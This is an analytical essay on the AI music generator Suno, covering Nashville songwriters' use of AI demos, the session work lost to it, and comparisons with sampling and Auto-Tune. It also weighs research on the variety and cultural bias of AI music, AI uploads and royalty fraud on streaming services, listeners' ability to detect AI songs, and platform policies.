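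Ownership gives writers another reason to avoid the subject. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that nobody can copyright a work made solely by AI, but that a work combining AI with enough human expression can qualify, as *Songwriting 2.0* explains. A writer who brings her own words and melody to Suno should therefore still own her song. It is much less clear who owns a guitar line that Suno added and the star's band then copied, and Reaves asked Harding what the protocol was in that case. Users outside the big music cities are confused too. WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, interviewed a woman named Greene who loved what Suno had done with her song but feared that the company now owned it.

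A songwriter who never mentions a Suno demo may simply be following custom rather than hiding anything. Records don't credit the people who played on the demo, and another of Saving Country Music's readers pointed out that nobody would expect the notes to a single to mention a demo made with MIDI, the standard system for playing electronic instruments by computer. But custom doesn't explain why people refuse to talk when a reporter asks. A journalist at WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, kept hearing about songwriters who used AI to change the voices on their demos, but could not get anyone to discuss it on the record.

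The musicians who speak openly about using Suno tend to have less to lose. Jack Tempchin, who wrote the Eagles' "Peaceful Easy Feeling" and co-wrote their "Already Gone", emailed Lefsetz to promote an album of his own songs performed by Suno. He had sung them into the app, including the wah-wah guitar part for one song. He was delighted that more than 4,000 people had remixed one of the songs in a Suno contest. The producer Timbaland also talks freely about using Suno, but he has a company built around an AI pop star to promote.

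Shulman told the Hollywood Reporter in 2026 that people were becoming "a little more comfortable being public" about using Suno, according to Black Enterprise. Nichols's interview that July fits that claim, although he accused other singers who deny using AI of "lying through their teeth".

### Who loses work

Reaves now saves $500 on each demo, money that someone else used to earn. A track guy who charges that much needs 200 demos a year, about four a week, to take in $100,000, so losing a few regular clients would hurt. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves's *Golden Hour*, told Harding that some musicians once made six figures from demo sessions alone. The songwriter Trannie Anderson called AI "the final nail in the coffin" for demo studios, which fits Greenberg's account of a trade already in decline.

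Tammy Rogers, a session player and member of the bluegrass band The SteelDrivers, has played on thousands of demos. She told American Songwriter that musicians are losing work to AI, and she worries most about young players, who used to learn on demos before moving up to sessions for released records. If that training disappears, Nashville could run short of good players years from now, even if stars keep hiring them.

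Demo singers are in a similar position. Christy told Rolling Stone about a singer who heard an AI demo and said, "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am." Studio assistants are also getting fewer jobs. The Decoder reports that the market for stock music, the ready-made tracks that smaller television productions buy, is practically "toast". Stock music is especially vulnerable because buyers mostly need a certain mood and length, and few viewers care who is playing. Lewis, who also writes for children's animation, called that market "low-hanging fruit" and said that "no one's working". But work in animation also depends on how many shows the studios order, so her remark doesn't show how much of the lost work is due to AI.

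Nearly all of this is testimony from people in the trade. It is credible because they see their own bookings fall and the price difference is so large, but it doesn't measure how much work has been lost. The published figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Lili McGrady said in Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios* that at least 24% of creators' royalties would be gone in two years. That is a forecast that includes losses to streaming fraud, and it covers royalties, while demo players live on session fees. Her company, Humanable, also sells certificates that music is human-made. Fortune used a heading saying that "98%" of jobs could be in trouble, but the professor it quoted was using the number loosely to mean everyone in music who isn't Taylor Swift.

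The musicians' union, which sets rates for demo sessions, could provide better evidence. A yearly count of union demo sessions in Nashville since about 2015 would show whether the decline sped up when Suno arrived, though it would miss track guys who work from home without a union contract.

Rogers is fairly hopeful. She remembers predictions that sampled strings and drum machines would replace live players, and says that real strings became more valued. Wilkins, in *The Country Music Industry Has Discovered That AI Can Crank Out Hits*, also sees a precedent. He describes Suno as the next step in a long drive for efficiency, and compares it to the "A Team", the small group of session musicians who sped up recording in Nashville in the 1960s. Neither precedent is very reassuring about demos, because the A Team got paid for its efficiency and a drum machine replaced only one player, whereas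 Suno replaces the whole band and the singer.

### Is everybody on it?

Anderson told Harding that the software's users range "from entry-level songwriters to the top dogs". WPLN reported that Harvey Mason Jr., who heads the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, went further and said he had seen AI "in every studio, in every session". Both are personal impressions, and Mason's is about AI in general. Anderson, Sherwood and Fitchuk don't use Suno, so at least three of the professionals Harding quotes by name are exceptions to "everybody".

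A.B. Eastwood, a producer who works in Nashville and Los Angeles, first saw someone turn to AI during a session in autumn 2025, when a co-producer suggested running their half-written song through Suno. He told Nashville Scene that it "felt like cheating". His experience suggests that Suno was not in use at every session before then, but the timing fits Harding's and Shulman's accounts of when use took off.

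Nashville is also a poor guide to the rest of music. Its writers make hundreds of songs a year for other people to sing, and each song needs a demo that may earn nothing. Pop writers who pitch to stars work much the same way. A band that writes its own material has nobody to pitch to, and a jazz trio or an orchestra has even less use for a 30-second demo. The reporting makes it plausible that most people who pitch songs for a living in Nashville now use Suno or work with someone who does, and that many stars have heard its demos, knowingly or not. Shulman has since made a more careful claim, which is probably close to the truth for writers who pitch songs. He told the Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't meet many producers and songwriters who aren't using Suno "at least a little bit".

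## Whether Suno pushes music forward as sampling did

Shulman defends Suno partly by comparing it to earlier music technologies such as digital recording and sampling. Musicians distrusted these tools at first, the argument goes, but cheap digital recording let people without a studio budget find an audience, and samplers let producers make music that nobody could have made before. Suno also makes music easier to create, so it should have the same results: "new people get discovered" and "new genres get invented".

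The history of the older tools is easier to check than whether Suno resembles them in the ways that made them fruitful. Good evidence of discovery would be musicians who had no way to reach an audience, gained one through Suno and kept it. Good evidence of a new genre would be several people independently making similar music that listeners can tell apart from earlier music, rather than a single odd track.

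Arguments of this kind also benefit from hindsight, because people remember the objections that now look foolish. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians campaigned against the recorded sound that was replacing cinema orchestras. Sound film led to much new music, but thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs for good.

### Sampling, drum machines and Auto-Tune

The history of sampling fully supports Shulman on new genres. Manufacturers first sold digital samplers largely to imitate acoustic instruments, but hip-hop producers used them to cut up old records, and by 1988 Public Enemy were building songs from dozens of fragments. A few years later, British producers sped up a drum solo of about six seconds from "Amen, Brother", a 1969 B-side by the Winstons, and made it the basis of jungle and then of drum and bass.

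The main objectors to sampling were the musicians on the old records. The Turtles, a 1960s pop group, sued the hip-hop trio De La Soul over a sample and settled out of court. Mark Volman of the Turtles called sampling "a longer term for theft".

The courts largely agreed with Volman. *Grand Upright v. Warner* (1991) concerned the rapper Biz Markie's sampling of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". His side had asked for permission and then released the album without it, which the judge took as proof that they knew they needed permission. The judge blocked further sales, opened his ruling with "Thou shalt not steal" and referred the matter to prosecutors, who brought no charges.

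In *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005), a federal appeals court went further and held that no sample of a recording was too small to need permission: "Get a license or do not sample." The rap group N.W.A had taken a two-second guitar chord from Funkadelic, lowered its pitch and looped it. The judges did not think the rule would stifle creativity, since anyone unwilling to pay could record their own version of the riff in a studio. Another appeals court rejected the rule in 2016, in a case about a 0.23-second horn sound in Madonna's "Vogue", so American law is still divided on very short samples.

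Licensing led many producers to cut down to one or two samples per song. Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola estimated in *Creative License* (2011) that the densest albums of the late 1980s would have lost money on every copy if the artists had cleared each sample at later prices. But unlicensed sampling had also hurt people. Gregory Coleman, who played the "Amen, Brother" solo, died in 2006 having received nothing for its use.

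Suno's supporters could fairly conclude that the new genres came before licensing and that strict rules would have prevented some of them. But a licence fee that a teenager with a sampler could not have afforded is an ordinary cost for a company worth billions of dollars, so if sampling is the precedent, Suno should pay for licences.

Drum machines raised no such problem. Roland's TR-808, released in 1980, made its sounds with electronic circuits, and its rival, the Linn LM-1, played drum recordings its inventor had made for the purpose. The objections were about jobs, and in 1982 the central London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesisers and drum machines, though this never became the union's policy. The 808 sold poorly, partly because it sounded little like real drums, and second-hand machines became cheap. Young producers bought them, and the drum machine became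 central to electro, house in Chicago and techno in Detroit.

Auto-Tune, software that corrects a singer's pitch, came out in 1997. Its makers meant the correction to be inaudible, but the producers of Cher's "Believe" (1998) set it to work so fast that her voice jumped mechanically between notes. To keep the technique secret, they told Sound On Sound that they had used a different device, so musicians were hiding their use of software long before Suno. T-Pain built a style on the effect, and it later became a standard sound in trap and Algerian raï. Jay-Z attacked it in "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)" in 2009, and the band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to that year's Grammys in protest. Rights were hardly an issue, because the software alters the singer's own performance.

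In all three cases, musicians found the new sound by using a machine in a way its makers had not planned. That could be difficult with Suno, because its users mostly type a request and wait, whereas a producer can push a sampler or a drum machine to its limits and hear exactly what each control does. Suno's training on listeners' preferences probably also steers the output away from ugly accidents like the one "Believe" made famous. Suno does have a slider for how "weird" a song should be, but the company designed it to do that.

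### What a prompt hands over

A sampler does nothing until somebody picks a record, chooses a passage and decides where it goes. A drum machine needs a pattern, and Auto-Tune needs a singer. A Suno user can leave the melody, chords, arrangement and performance to the software.

The rapper Tyga met this objection in August 2026, after he admitted using AI for some of the retro instrumental parts on his 1980s-style project $TARFACE. He compared AI to Auto-Tune, which the public had also rejected before it became routine. *Az AI zene hivatalosan is elérte a mainstreamet*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, replied that Auto-Tune modifies an existing performance, whereas generative AI can create melodies, arrangements or whole recordings. The article is right about the technology but a little unfair to Tyga, who said he had written the lyrics and sung the vocals himself.

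His case also points to the best reply on Suno's behalf, which is that many users bring their own material. Casini, who works at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, and several colleagues collected 81,434 songs that Suno listed publicly between May and October 2024. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, report that 20,589 of them carried a description from which Suno's software had written the lyrics. That leaves:

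81,434 − 20,589 = 60,845 songs, or about 75%

About 15% of the Suno songs were instrumental or nearly so. Even if all of these are among the 75%, users would still have supplied the words for around 60% of all the songs.

Not all the users who supplied lyrics wrote them. Some pasted in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" or the sea shanty "Wellerman", and a small cluster of lyrics contained apologies of the kind a chatbot gives when it refuses a request. The sample also covers only published songs, which people presumably worked on harder than those they discarded. Still, a large share of users probably contributed at least the words.

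Uploaded recordings are harder to count. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), which drew on 33,626 posts from Reddit's Suno forum, notes that members can label a song "Audio Upload" or "Human Written Lyrics". The labels suggest that users think the difference matters.

Casini and colleagues found that some users also try to direct the music by putting instructions in square brackets among the lyrics. Most are simple, such as "verse" or "guitar solo", but occasionally they specify chord progressions or exact durations. Users have noticed that Suno's model tends to ignore long instructions and sometimes sings them. Putting instructions in the lyrics is the closest thing in the data to the misuse that made earlier tools interesting.

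How well the comparison with sampling holds depends on how a person uses Suno. A songwriter who uploads a guitar part and a vocal still makes most of the choices that a sampling producer would make. Someone who types a one-line prompt is closer to a customer commissioning a song, who isn't credited with composing it.

### New people

Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, is the best-known person discovered through Suno. She writes lyrics, many of them about her own life, and uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs by Xania Monet, a singer who exists only as an AI voice and image. Hallwood Media, run by a former head of Geffen Records, signed Jones in September 2025, after Billboard reported offers of up to $3 million. Monet has also had enough airplay to enter a Billboard radio chart, as Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research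 Finds* mentions.

Jones had no record deal before and has one now, so Shulman can fairly cite her as an example. The R&B singer Kehlani complained that the person behind Monet was doing none of the work, which is wrong if Jones writes the words. But R&B fans care a lot about singing, and Suno generates the singing. The industry discovered a lyricist, who in an earlier decade would have needed a singer and a producer to believe in her. Hallwood is not a neutral judge of her promise, since it invested in Suno two months after signing her.

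Jeff Kaiser is probably more typical. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), he describes keeping his lyrics in a notebook for almost thirty years because he couldn't play an instrument and had nobody to give them to. His first prompt to Suno was "Country song. Male singer. Acoustic guitar. Slow tempo." A minute later he was listening to one of his own songs, and he was still thrilled 26 songs later.

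Kaiser's pleasure is real, and critics who talk only about theft and spam rarely account for it. But he found a way to hear his songs, which is different from finding listeners. Cheap recording had already removed most of the barrier to releasing music before Suno existed. In 2022, 80% of the artists on Spotify had fewer than 50 monthly listeners, according to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025), an essay from the public broadcaster NPR. Attention was scarce for most of those artists. Suno adds songs without adding hours in which to hear them, so it may help people like Jones while making every other newcomer a little harder to find.

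In June 2026 Suno announced Spark, an incubator for independent musicians, in an attempt to promote newcomers directly. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reported that the terms require artists to promote the company and never criticise it. Any success stories from Spark will therefore be poor evidence of what its musicians think.

To measure discovery properly, a researcher would track everyone who released a first song in a given month, with or without Suno, and compare what share of each group had a steady audience two years later. Suno has so many users that a few will succeed whether or not it improves their chances, so individual cases like Jones's cannot show whether it helps.

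### New genres

Timbaland has made the most explicit attempt to found a genre on Suno. Around 2000 he produced some of the strangest hits on American radio, for Missy Elliott and Aaliyah. In June 2025 his new company, Stage Zero, presented TaTa, an AI singer he described as an "autonomous music artist". One of his co-founders told Rolling Stone that they would "pioneer a new genre of music" called A-pop, short for artificial pop.

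The method was less radical than the announcement made it sound. Timbaland uploads a demo to Suno, which returns versions of it in other styles, and people then write the lyrics. A Suno feature called Persona keeps the voice the same from song to song. Days after the launch, people complained about a video in which Timbaland put a beat by the producer K Fresh into Suno without permission and got back something very close to the original. Michigan Public called the result a "flagrant facsimile". Young Guru pleaded with Timbaland on Instagram to stop.

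TaTa's first single came out in October 2025. Ratings Game Music's *Timbaland Introduces Hybrid Artist Tata Taktumi with New Single “Pulse X Glitch”* (2025), a review on a small blog, gave it five out of five and praised Timbaland's "signature bounce" in the first half, a style he had developed more than twenty years earlier. The review already called TaTa a "hybrid artist". When she signed to Pacific Music Group, its chief executive talked of "revealing her human identity", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Timbaland’s AI artist TaTa Taktumi signs with Ne-Yo’s Pacific Music Group*. *New single marks the latest project*, publicity for a later single, calls her "human led" and stresses her "real vocals".

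A-pop therefore got its name before it had any songs, whereas in house and jungle many producers were making similar records before the names stuck. A-pop's first star has since become steadily less artificial. Other AI acts have mostly entered existing genres. H3ARUS, a five-member K-pop boy group generated entirely by AI, debuted in November 2026 with music that Pyo (2026) describes in *Virtual, AI acts crowd K-pop debut week* as disco-based pop-funk.

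Suno has been public for only three years, so it may be too early to expect a new genre from it. AI can also extend what a musician does. The composer Holly Herndon trained a model on her own voice and used it to develop new vocal techniques. However, she built her own tool around her own material, which is very different from typing a description into somebody else's tool.

### How varied AI music is

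New genres are more likely to come from a tool that can produce unfamiliar sounds. Shulman cares about variety too. On the podcast 20VC in January 2025, he complained that the melodies, harmonies and structures of pop songs had become "much more homogenous", according to Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks* (2025).

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested how much variety music generators produce. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026), in *MADlibs*, wrote prompts in five ways, ranging from an empty prompt to random sentences built from musical vocabulary. They gave 10,000 prompts of each kind to three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, which makes 150,000 clips in all. Another model then turned each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how it sounds. The distance between two clips with embeddings a and b is

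d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance between two tracks was 0.61 for human recordings, 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step, the newest of the three models and the one that followed its prompts most closely.

On typical musical features, changing the style of prompt also made only about a quarter to a third as much difference as changing the model. One prompting method had just 64 possible prompts, yet it led to about as many songs in G major as far richer methods did. The models overused common keys, piano, drums and bass, but their tempos varied at least as much as those of human music.

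Those averages may overstate the gap in variety. Keating and colleagues asked the models for instrumentals only, while the human collection included songs with vocals, and singing adds variety. They also didn't test Suno, whose models are larger and secret. No one selected or edited the clips, which a musician would do.

A study from ETH Zurich did include Suno. Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*, took about 9,300 real artists from 79 countries and had a language model write a style description and lyrics for each. They used these to generate some 73,000 tracks with Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, then compared the results with the artists' real recordings. One of their measures, the kernel audio distance, rests on the quantity

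(average similarity among real tracks) + (average similarity among generated tracks) − 2 × (average similarity between real and generated tracks)

The distance is close to zero if the two sets sound alike overall. With one of the three embedding models, Suno's distance was 6.6 for Northern America, 12.4 for sub-Saharan Africa and 14.9 for Southern Asia. All four services did worse on African and Southern Asian music than on Northern American music. When the researchers asked Suno for opera or for ghazal, a form of South Asian sung poetry, the results were closer to real pop than to real opera or ghazal.

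Solak and colleagues used version 4 of Suno, from late 2024, so v6 may do better. The most likely cause of the bias is the supply of recordings. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) examined research datasets with more than a million hours of audio and found that only 14.6% of it was music from the Global South. Suno keeps its own data secret, but recordings from poorer countries are probably scarce there too. The paper adds that Suno may round the microtones of Arabic maqam to the nearest Western note. Shulman says users have made microtonal music with Suno. Both could be true if the model can produce such notes but doesn't unless someone works hard to get them.

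*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) supports this reading for the kind of model it examined. It attributes the bias to the text interface, which leans towards English, and reports no comparable gap in the range of sounds the model has learned. If so, a musician who uploads a recording might get further from Western pop than one who types a description. In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025), a study of how producers use such models, some worried that weak results in subgenres and less common music would make everything sound more alike.

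None of this proves Suno can't produce a new genre. Most music people made with samplers was also unremarkable, and jungle came from a few producers doing something extreme. An average over 150,000 random prompts is weak evidence of what a few obsessive users might find.

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University comes closer to testing what musicians do with the technology. Jose Oros, a doctoral student, and two professors asked 140 musically trained people to write a 15-second melody on a small keyboard. A randomly selected group could first generate tunes with Udio, Suno's competitor, for inspiration. Other people rated the melodies written without AI as more creative, and the AI-assisted ones were slower and had fewer notes. Random assignment makes this good evidence that Udio caused the difference, at least for a short task with little time to learn the tool. It is weaker evidence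 about a producer who has used Suno every day for a year.

### Ten thousand hours

Shulman's view of skill is less clear than his view of history. He told the Guardian that the best music would still take 10,000 hours, but a year earlier he had said on 20VC that taste was increasingly all that mattered in art and that skill would matter much less, according to Complete Music Update.

On the same podcast, Shulman said it was "not really enjoyable" to make music now, because it takes so much practice to get good at an instrument or production software, and that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Musicians on Twitter were scathing, and one wrote that nobody could misunderstand making music more completely. Shulman replied on 13 January 2025 that he had "expressed an idea badly", according to Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised* (2025). He said he hadn't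 meant to discourage people from learning music, though the quote made it sound that way, and that the fault was his, not the interviewer's. Eighteen months later, TechRadar made the remark its quote of the day, under a headline calling it "a faux pas with serious ramifications" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'It's not really enjoyable to make music now'*).

Shulman's remark about enjoyment is more consistent with the 10,000 hours than his critics allowed. Gladwell took the figure from a 1993 study of violinists in Berlin by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues, who estimated that the best students had practised for about 10,000 hours on average by the age of 20. As Ericsson later complained, this was an average and not a threshold. He and his colleagues also argued in the 1993 paper that this sort of practice is not enjoyable in itself, and that people put up with it in order to improve.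 Shulman was wrong to say "making music", which also includes playing with friends, performing and writing songs, because his complaint was about practice.

His prediction that skill will matter much less is harder to reconcile with the 10,000 hours. He could mean that people will spend those hours learning to judge music rather than to play it. In January 2026 an Associated Press reporter watched him and Christian Steinmetz, a research scientist at Suno, judge a song they were working on. They found the flute line promising but thought the percussion needed work, WBUR reported. But Shulman's own years of playing surely help him hear what is wrong with a percussion part. The NPR essay likewise attributes Timbaland's taste to years of observation and practice. If people acquire taste largely by making music, a tool that lets them skip the making could leave them with less taste.

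Kaiser's story offers some evidence against that worry. He began with no musical training and wrote prompts largely by guesswork for nine months, with help from ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some songs took dozens of attempts. After finding a seven-page guide to Suno, he started to specify the type of voice, the sound of the room and what to leave out, including "no organ". He worked out the exclusions by listening to versions he didn't like. That is a kind of ear training, and he plainly enjoyed it, since he lost whole afternoons to it. But it took him months, not the decade or so a violinist needs, and some of what he learned applies only to Suno.

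## AI slop and the volume of AI songs on streaming services

The complaint about slop is mostly about songs that people upload in bulk to streaming services, which divide a shared pool of royalties among everyone whose music gets played. Shulman thought the funny song he had made with his four-year-old was "fantastic", and only his family can judge what it is worth to them, but a song that delights its maker can still add to the clutter on those services.

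Most of Suno's 7 million songs a day never get that far. Deezer, a French streaming service that checks new tracks with its own AI detector, was receiving about 60,000 AI tracks a day in January 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The MBW Database*. Even if Suno had made all of them, the share would be:

60,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 0.9%

Distributors, which deliver independent artists' music to streaming services, usually send each release to all the big ones, so the share is probably similar on other services. Shulman's family song is therefore representative of about 99% of what Suno makes. The problem is the other 1%, which is enough to rival the combined output of all human musicians who release music.

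### How many AI songs there are, and who hears them

Deezer (2025) reported in November that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over a third of all deliveries, and that up to 70% of their streams were fraudulent. The Guardian cited these figures, but they were already out of date when the interview appeared, and the numbers have kept rising. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

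| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Other new tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% at peak | 90,000 |

Human musicians have kept releasing about as much music as before, and AI tracks have added to that. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that more than 42 million AI tracks were detected between January 2025 and August 2026. That is more than the daily figures imply. Deezer counted 13.4 million in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the next eight months would bring the total to only about 35 million. The detector may also have found AI songs among music already in the catalogue.

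Deezer's detector looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, most of them inaudible to people. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026) reports that the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. If those rates are right, it wrongly flags at most about nine human tracks a day. Deezer sells the detector and produced the figures itself, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the trend.

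Very little of this music finds an audience. Fully AI-generated tracks drew about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025 and between 1% and 3% by June 2026. Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays in 2025 fraudulent. If that rate still applies, genuine plays of AI songs make up this much of all listening on Deezer:

0.15 × 1% = 0.15% at the low end

0.15 × 3% = 0.45% at the high end

That is between one play in 670 and one in 220. The true share could be higher, since "up to 85%" may describe the worst month. Comparing half of new uploads with 1% to 3% of plays is also a little unfair, because the plays cover the whole catalogue, including decades of hits, and most new human songs go unheard too.

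Deezer attributes the low share to keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It is also a small service, with 9.7 million subscribers according to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025), while Spotify has more than 250 million. So AI music may do better on other services.

The best evidence on that comes from people who switch to Deezer and bring their libraries with them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who did this in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track. False alarms cannot explain most of this, because at an error rate of one in 10,000, a library of 1,000 human songs has about a 10% chance of containing a wrongly flagged one. But the 57% includes people with just one AI track, and someone with thousands of saved songs may have heard that track only once.

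Deezer contrasted the 57% with a survey of listeners in eight countries, in which 74% of streaming users thought their playlists were free of AI music. The two figures come from different groups of people, but if their libraries are alike, at least 31% of users must be mistaken, because 74% and 57% add up to 31 points more than 100%.

### How streaming fraud works

Streaming fraud means using bots to play tracks so that the tracks' owner collects royalties. It works because most services pay pro rata. Each month, the service puts part of its income into a pool and divides the pool according to plays. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers, who play 700,000 songs in a month, and their fees put $7,000 into the pool. Each play earns one cent, so a band with 10,000 plays gets $100.

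A fraudster now generates a few thousand songs and uploads them through a distributor under dozens of invented artist names. The next step is to open ten subscriber accounts, which add $70 to the pool, and have a program play the songs on them day and night. At 600 plays a day each, the ten accounts produce 180,000 plays in a month. The pool now has to cover 880,000 plays:

$7,070 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 0.80 cents per play

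The fraudster: 180,000 plays ≈ $1,446

The band: 10,000 plays ≈ $80

The band has lost a fifth of its income, although just as many people listened to it as before. The fraudster has spent about $100 on subscriptions.

A fraudster who can make songs at little cost can hide fake plays by spreading them over many tracks. If one unknown track gets 180,000 plays in a month, somebody will notice, but 3,000 tracks with 60 plays each look like the work of struggling musicians. Since 2024, Spotify has made this harder by paying nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year. At 60 plays a month, none of the 3,000 tracks would qualify, so the fraudster would have to use fewer songs, which would make discovery more likely.

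Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, admitted in court in 2026 that he had run a fraud of this kind with hundreds of thousands of AI songs (Venable, 2026). According to the 2024 indictment, he calculated in a 2017 email to himself that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent each, that is about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Smith wrote the email six years before Suno's public launch and needed an AI company to supply his songs in bulk, but anyone with a cheap subscription can now make their own.

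When a service detects the bot plays and excludes them from the calculation, the band in the example gets its $100 back. Deezer does this, and says AI music therefore has a minimal effect on human artists' royalties there. That is plausible for the bot plays Deezer detects, but nobody knows how many it misses.

AI songs also account for at most a third of the fraud. Deezer classed 8% of all its streams in 2025 as fraudulent, and even on the highest figures, fraudulent plays of AI songs come to about 2.6% of all streams (0.85 × 3%).

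Deezer goes further and says that fraud is evidently "the primary purpose" of uploading AI tracks. Its numbers don't establish that, because a few songs played by bots can account for most of the plays. If bots played five of 100 AI songs 170 times each, and the other 95 shared 150 human plays, 85% of the plays would be fraudulent, but 95% of the songs could come from hobbyists like Jeff Kaiser, who only wanted someone to hear their lyrics. Deezer could answer the question by publishing the share of AI tracks, rather than of plays, that it has linked to fraud.

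AI songs with genuine listeners also dilute the royalty pool, since each play takes a share that would have gone to someone else. That is ordinary competition, though musicians may still object if the AI was trained on their recordings. Deezer often cites a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, the international body for royalty societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Genuine listening to AI songs on Deezer is still far below that level.

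### Whether listeners can tell

Deezer's best-known finding is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music, which would make AI songs hard to skip. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks online, two AI and one real, to 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, with quotas to match each country's population. Participants had to decide whether each track was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed.

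Failing meant getting at least one of the three wrong, as O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, explained for The Verge. Someone who was right about two tracks counted the same as someone who was wrong about all of them. A person who tossed a coin for each track would pass one time in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Only 3% of Deezer's listeners passed, far fewer than if they had all guessed at random. Many of them may have ticked a "don't know" option, but more likely something about these particular songs misled them.

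O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, and together they were right 43% of the time (13 of 30 judgements), which is close to chance. Several said one song was so terrible and so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and guessed it was real. With only three songs, one oddity can distort the result. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still repeated the 3% figure in August 2026 as a measure of how well people can tell the difference.

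*Echoes of Humanity*, which collected songs from Reddit's Suno forum, is a better test because the researchers didn't make the AI songs or choose them to suit themselves. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one made with Suno and one recorded by an independent artist before Suno existed. The last pair checked whether people were paying attention, using Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song that began with a statement that it was not human. After the researchers excluded those who failed the check, 308 people remained.

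When the two songs were a random pair, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the songs were very similar, the figure was 66%, or 75% if they had lyrics. *Echoes of Humanity* suggests that a close comparison makes the differences easier to hear, especially in the voice. But 43% of all answers were "both", "neither" or "can't say", which were always wrong. If those count as failures, about a third of the answers were right. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved since.

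Musical experience helped in that study, especially more than ten years of playing an instrument. It helped less in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a 2026 blind test of people with at least three years of conservatory-level training. They judged the AI pieces about as accurately as chance and misjudged most of the human ones. The AI pieces came from a small generator built to imitate a personal style, so the result may not apply to Suno.

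The evidence on whether people like AI music is more favourable to Shulman than the evidence on whether they can identify it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) summarises three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music. That preference disappeared within 60 seconds of hearing a song, and people rated the same AI song as highly whether it was labelled AI or human. However, even those who enjoyed AI music were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it.

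These results support Shulman's view that whether a song is slop depends partly on the listener. They also suggest that people hold back from AI music for reasons other than its sound. One reason may be that they listen to it differently. Many people imagine a story as they listen to music, and *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* reports that believing AI made the music can suppress this. However, none of the studies tests the effect of the number of AI songs, and a listener who enjoys one may still not want to search through 90,000 a day.

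Attitudes to AI music seem to be growing more negative even as the music improves. According to Michigan Public, a survey by the data company Luminate found that interest in it fell between May and November 2025, mainly because people who had been positive turned negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

### What the services allow

Shulman told the Guardian that he didn't want to be "the arbiter". It is reasonable for him to refuse to judge other people's taste, but the streaming services have found ways to limit AI music without anyone deciding whether a song is good.

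Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has the strictest rule. In January 2026 it banned music made wholly or largely with generative AI, and the use of AI to impersonate other artists. The distributor Believe has blocked tracks made with Suno. A ban is hard to enforce without a detector, and it excludes Kaiser as well as the fraudsters.

Deezer accepts AI songs but labels them and doesn't recommend them. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks that had been used for fraud or had gone unplayed for six months. A filter due in December will let users remove AI songs from search results. In Deezer's surveys, 45% of streaming users wanted such a filter in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in an interview carried by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) that the filter won't cover songs made with some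 help from AI, which are harder to detect. In the 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted those songs labelled too.

Qobuz, a smaller French service, also detects and labels AI music automatically, according to SoundGuys. Apple Music instead asks creators to mark AI material with its Transparency Tags, which the technology site DIGIT calls an honour system. The denials on SubmitHub show the weakness of relying on creators' declarations.

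Spotify has the most listeners and one of the loosest policies on AI music. Neon Music reported that, as of spring 2026, it had not banned AI songs, required labels on them, or committed to keeping them out of recommendations. It had a filter for mass uploads and was testing a feature that lets artists say how they used AI. It also removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, though spam includes duplicates and other tricks that don't require AI.

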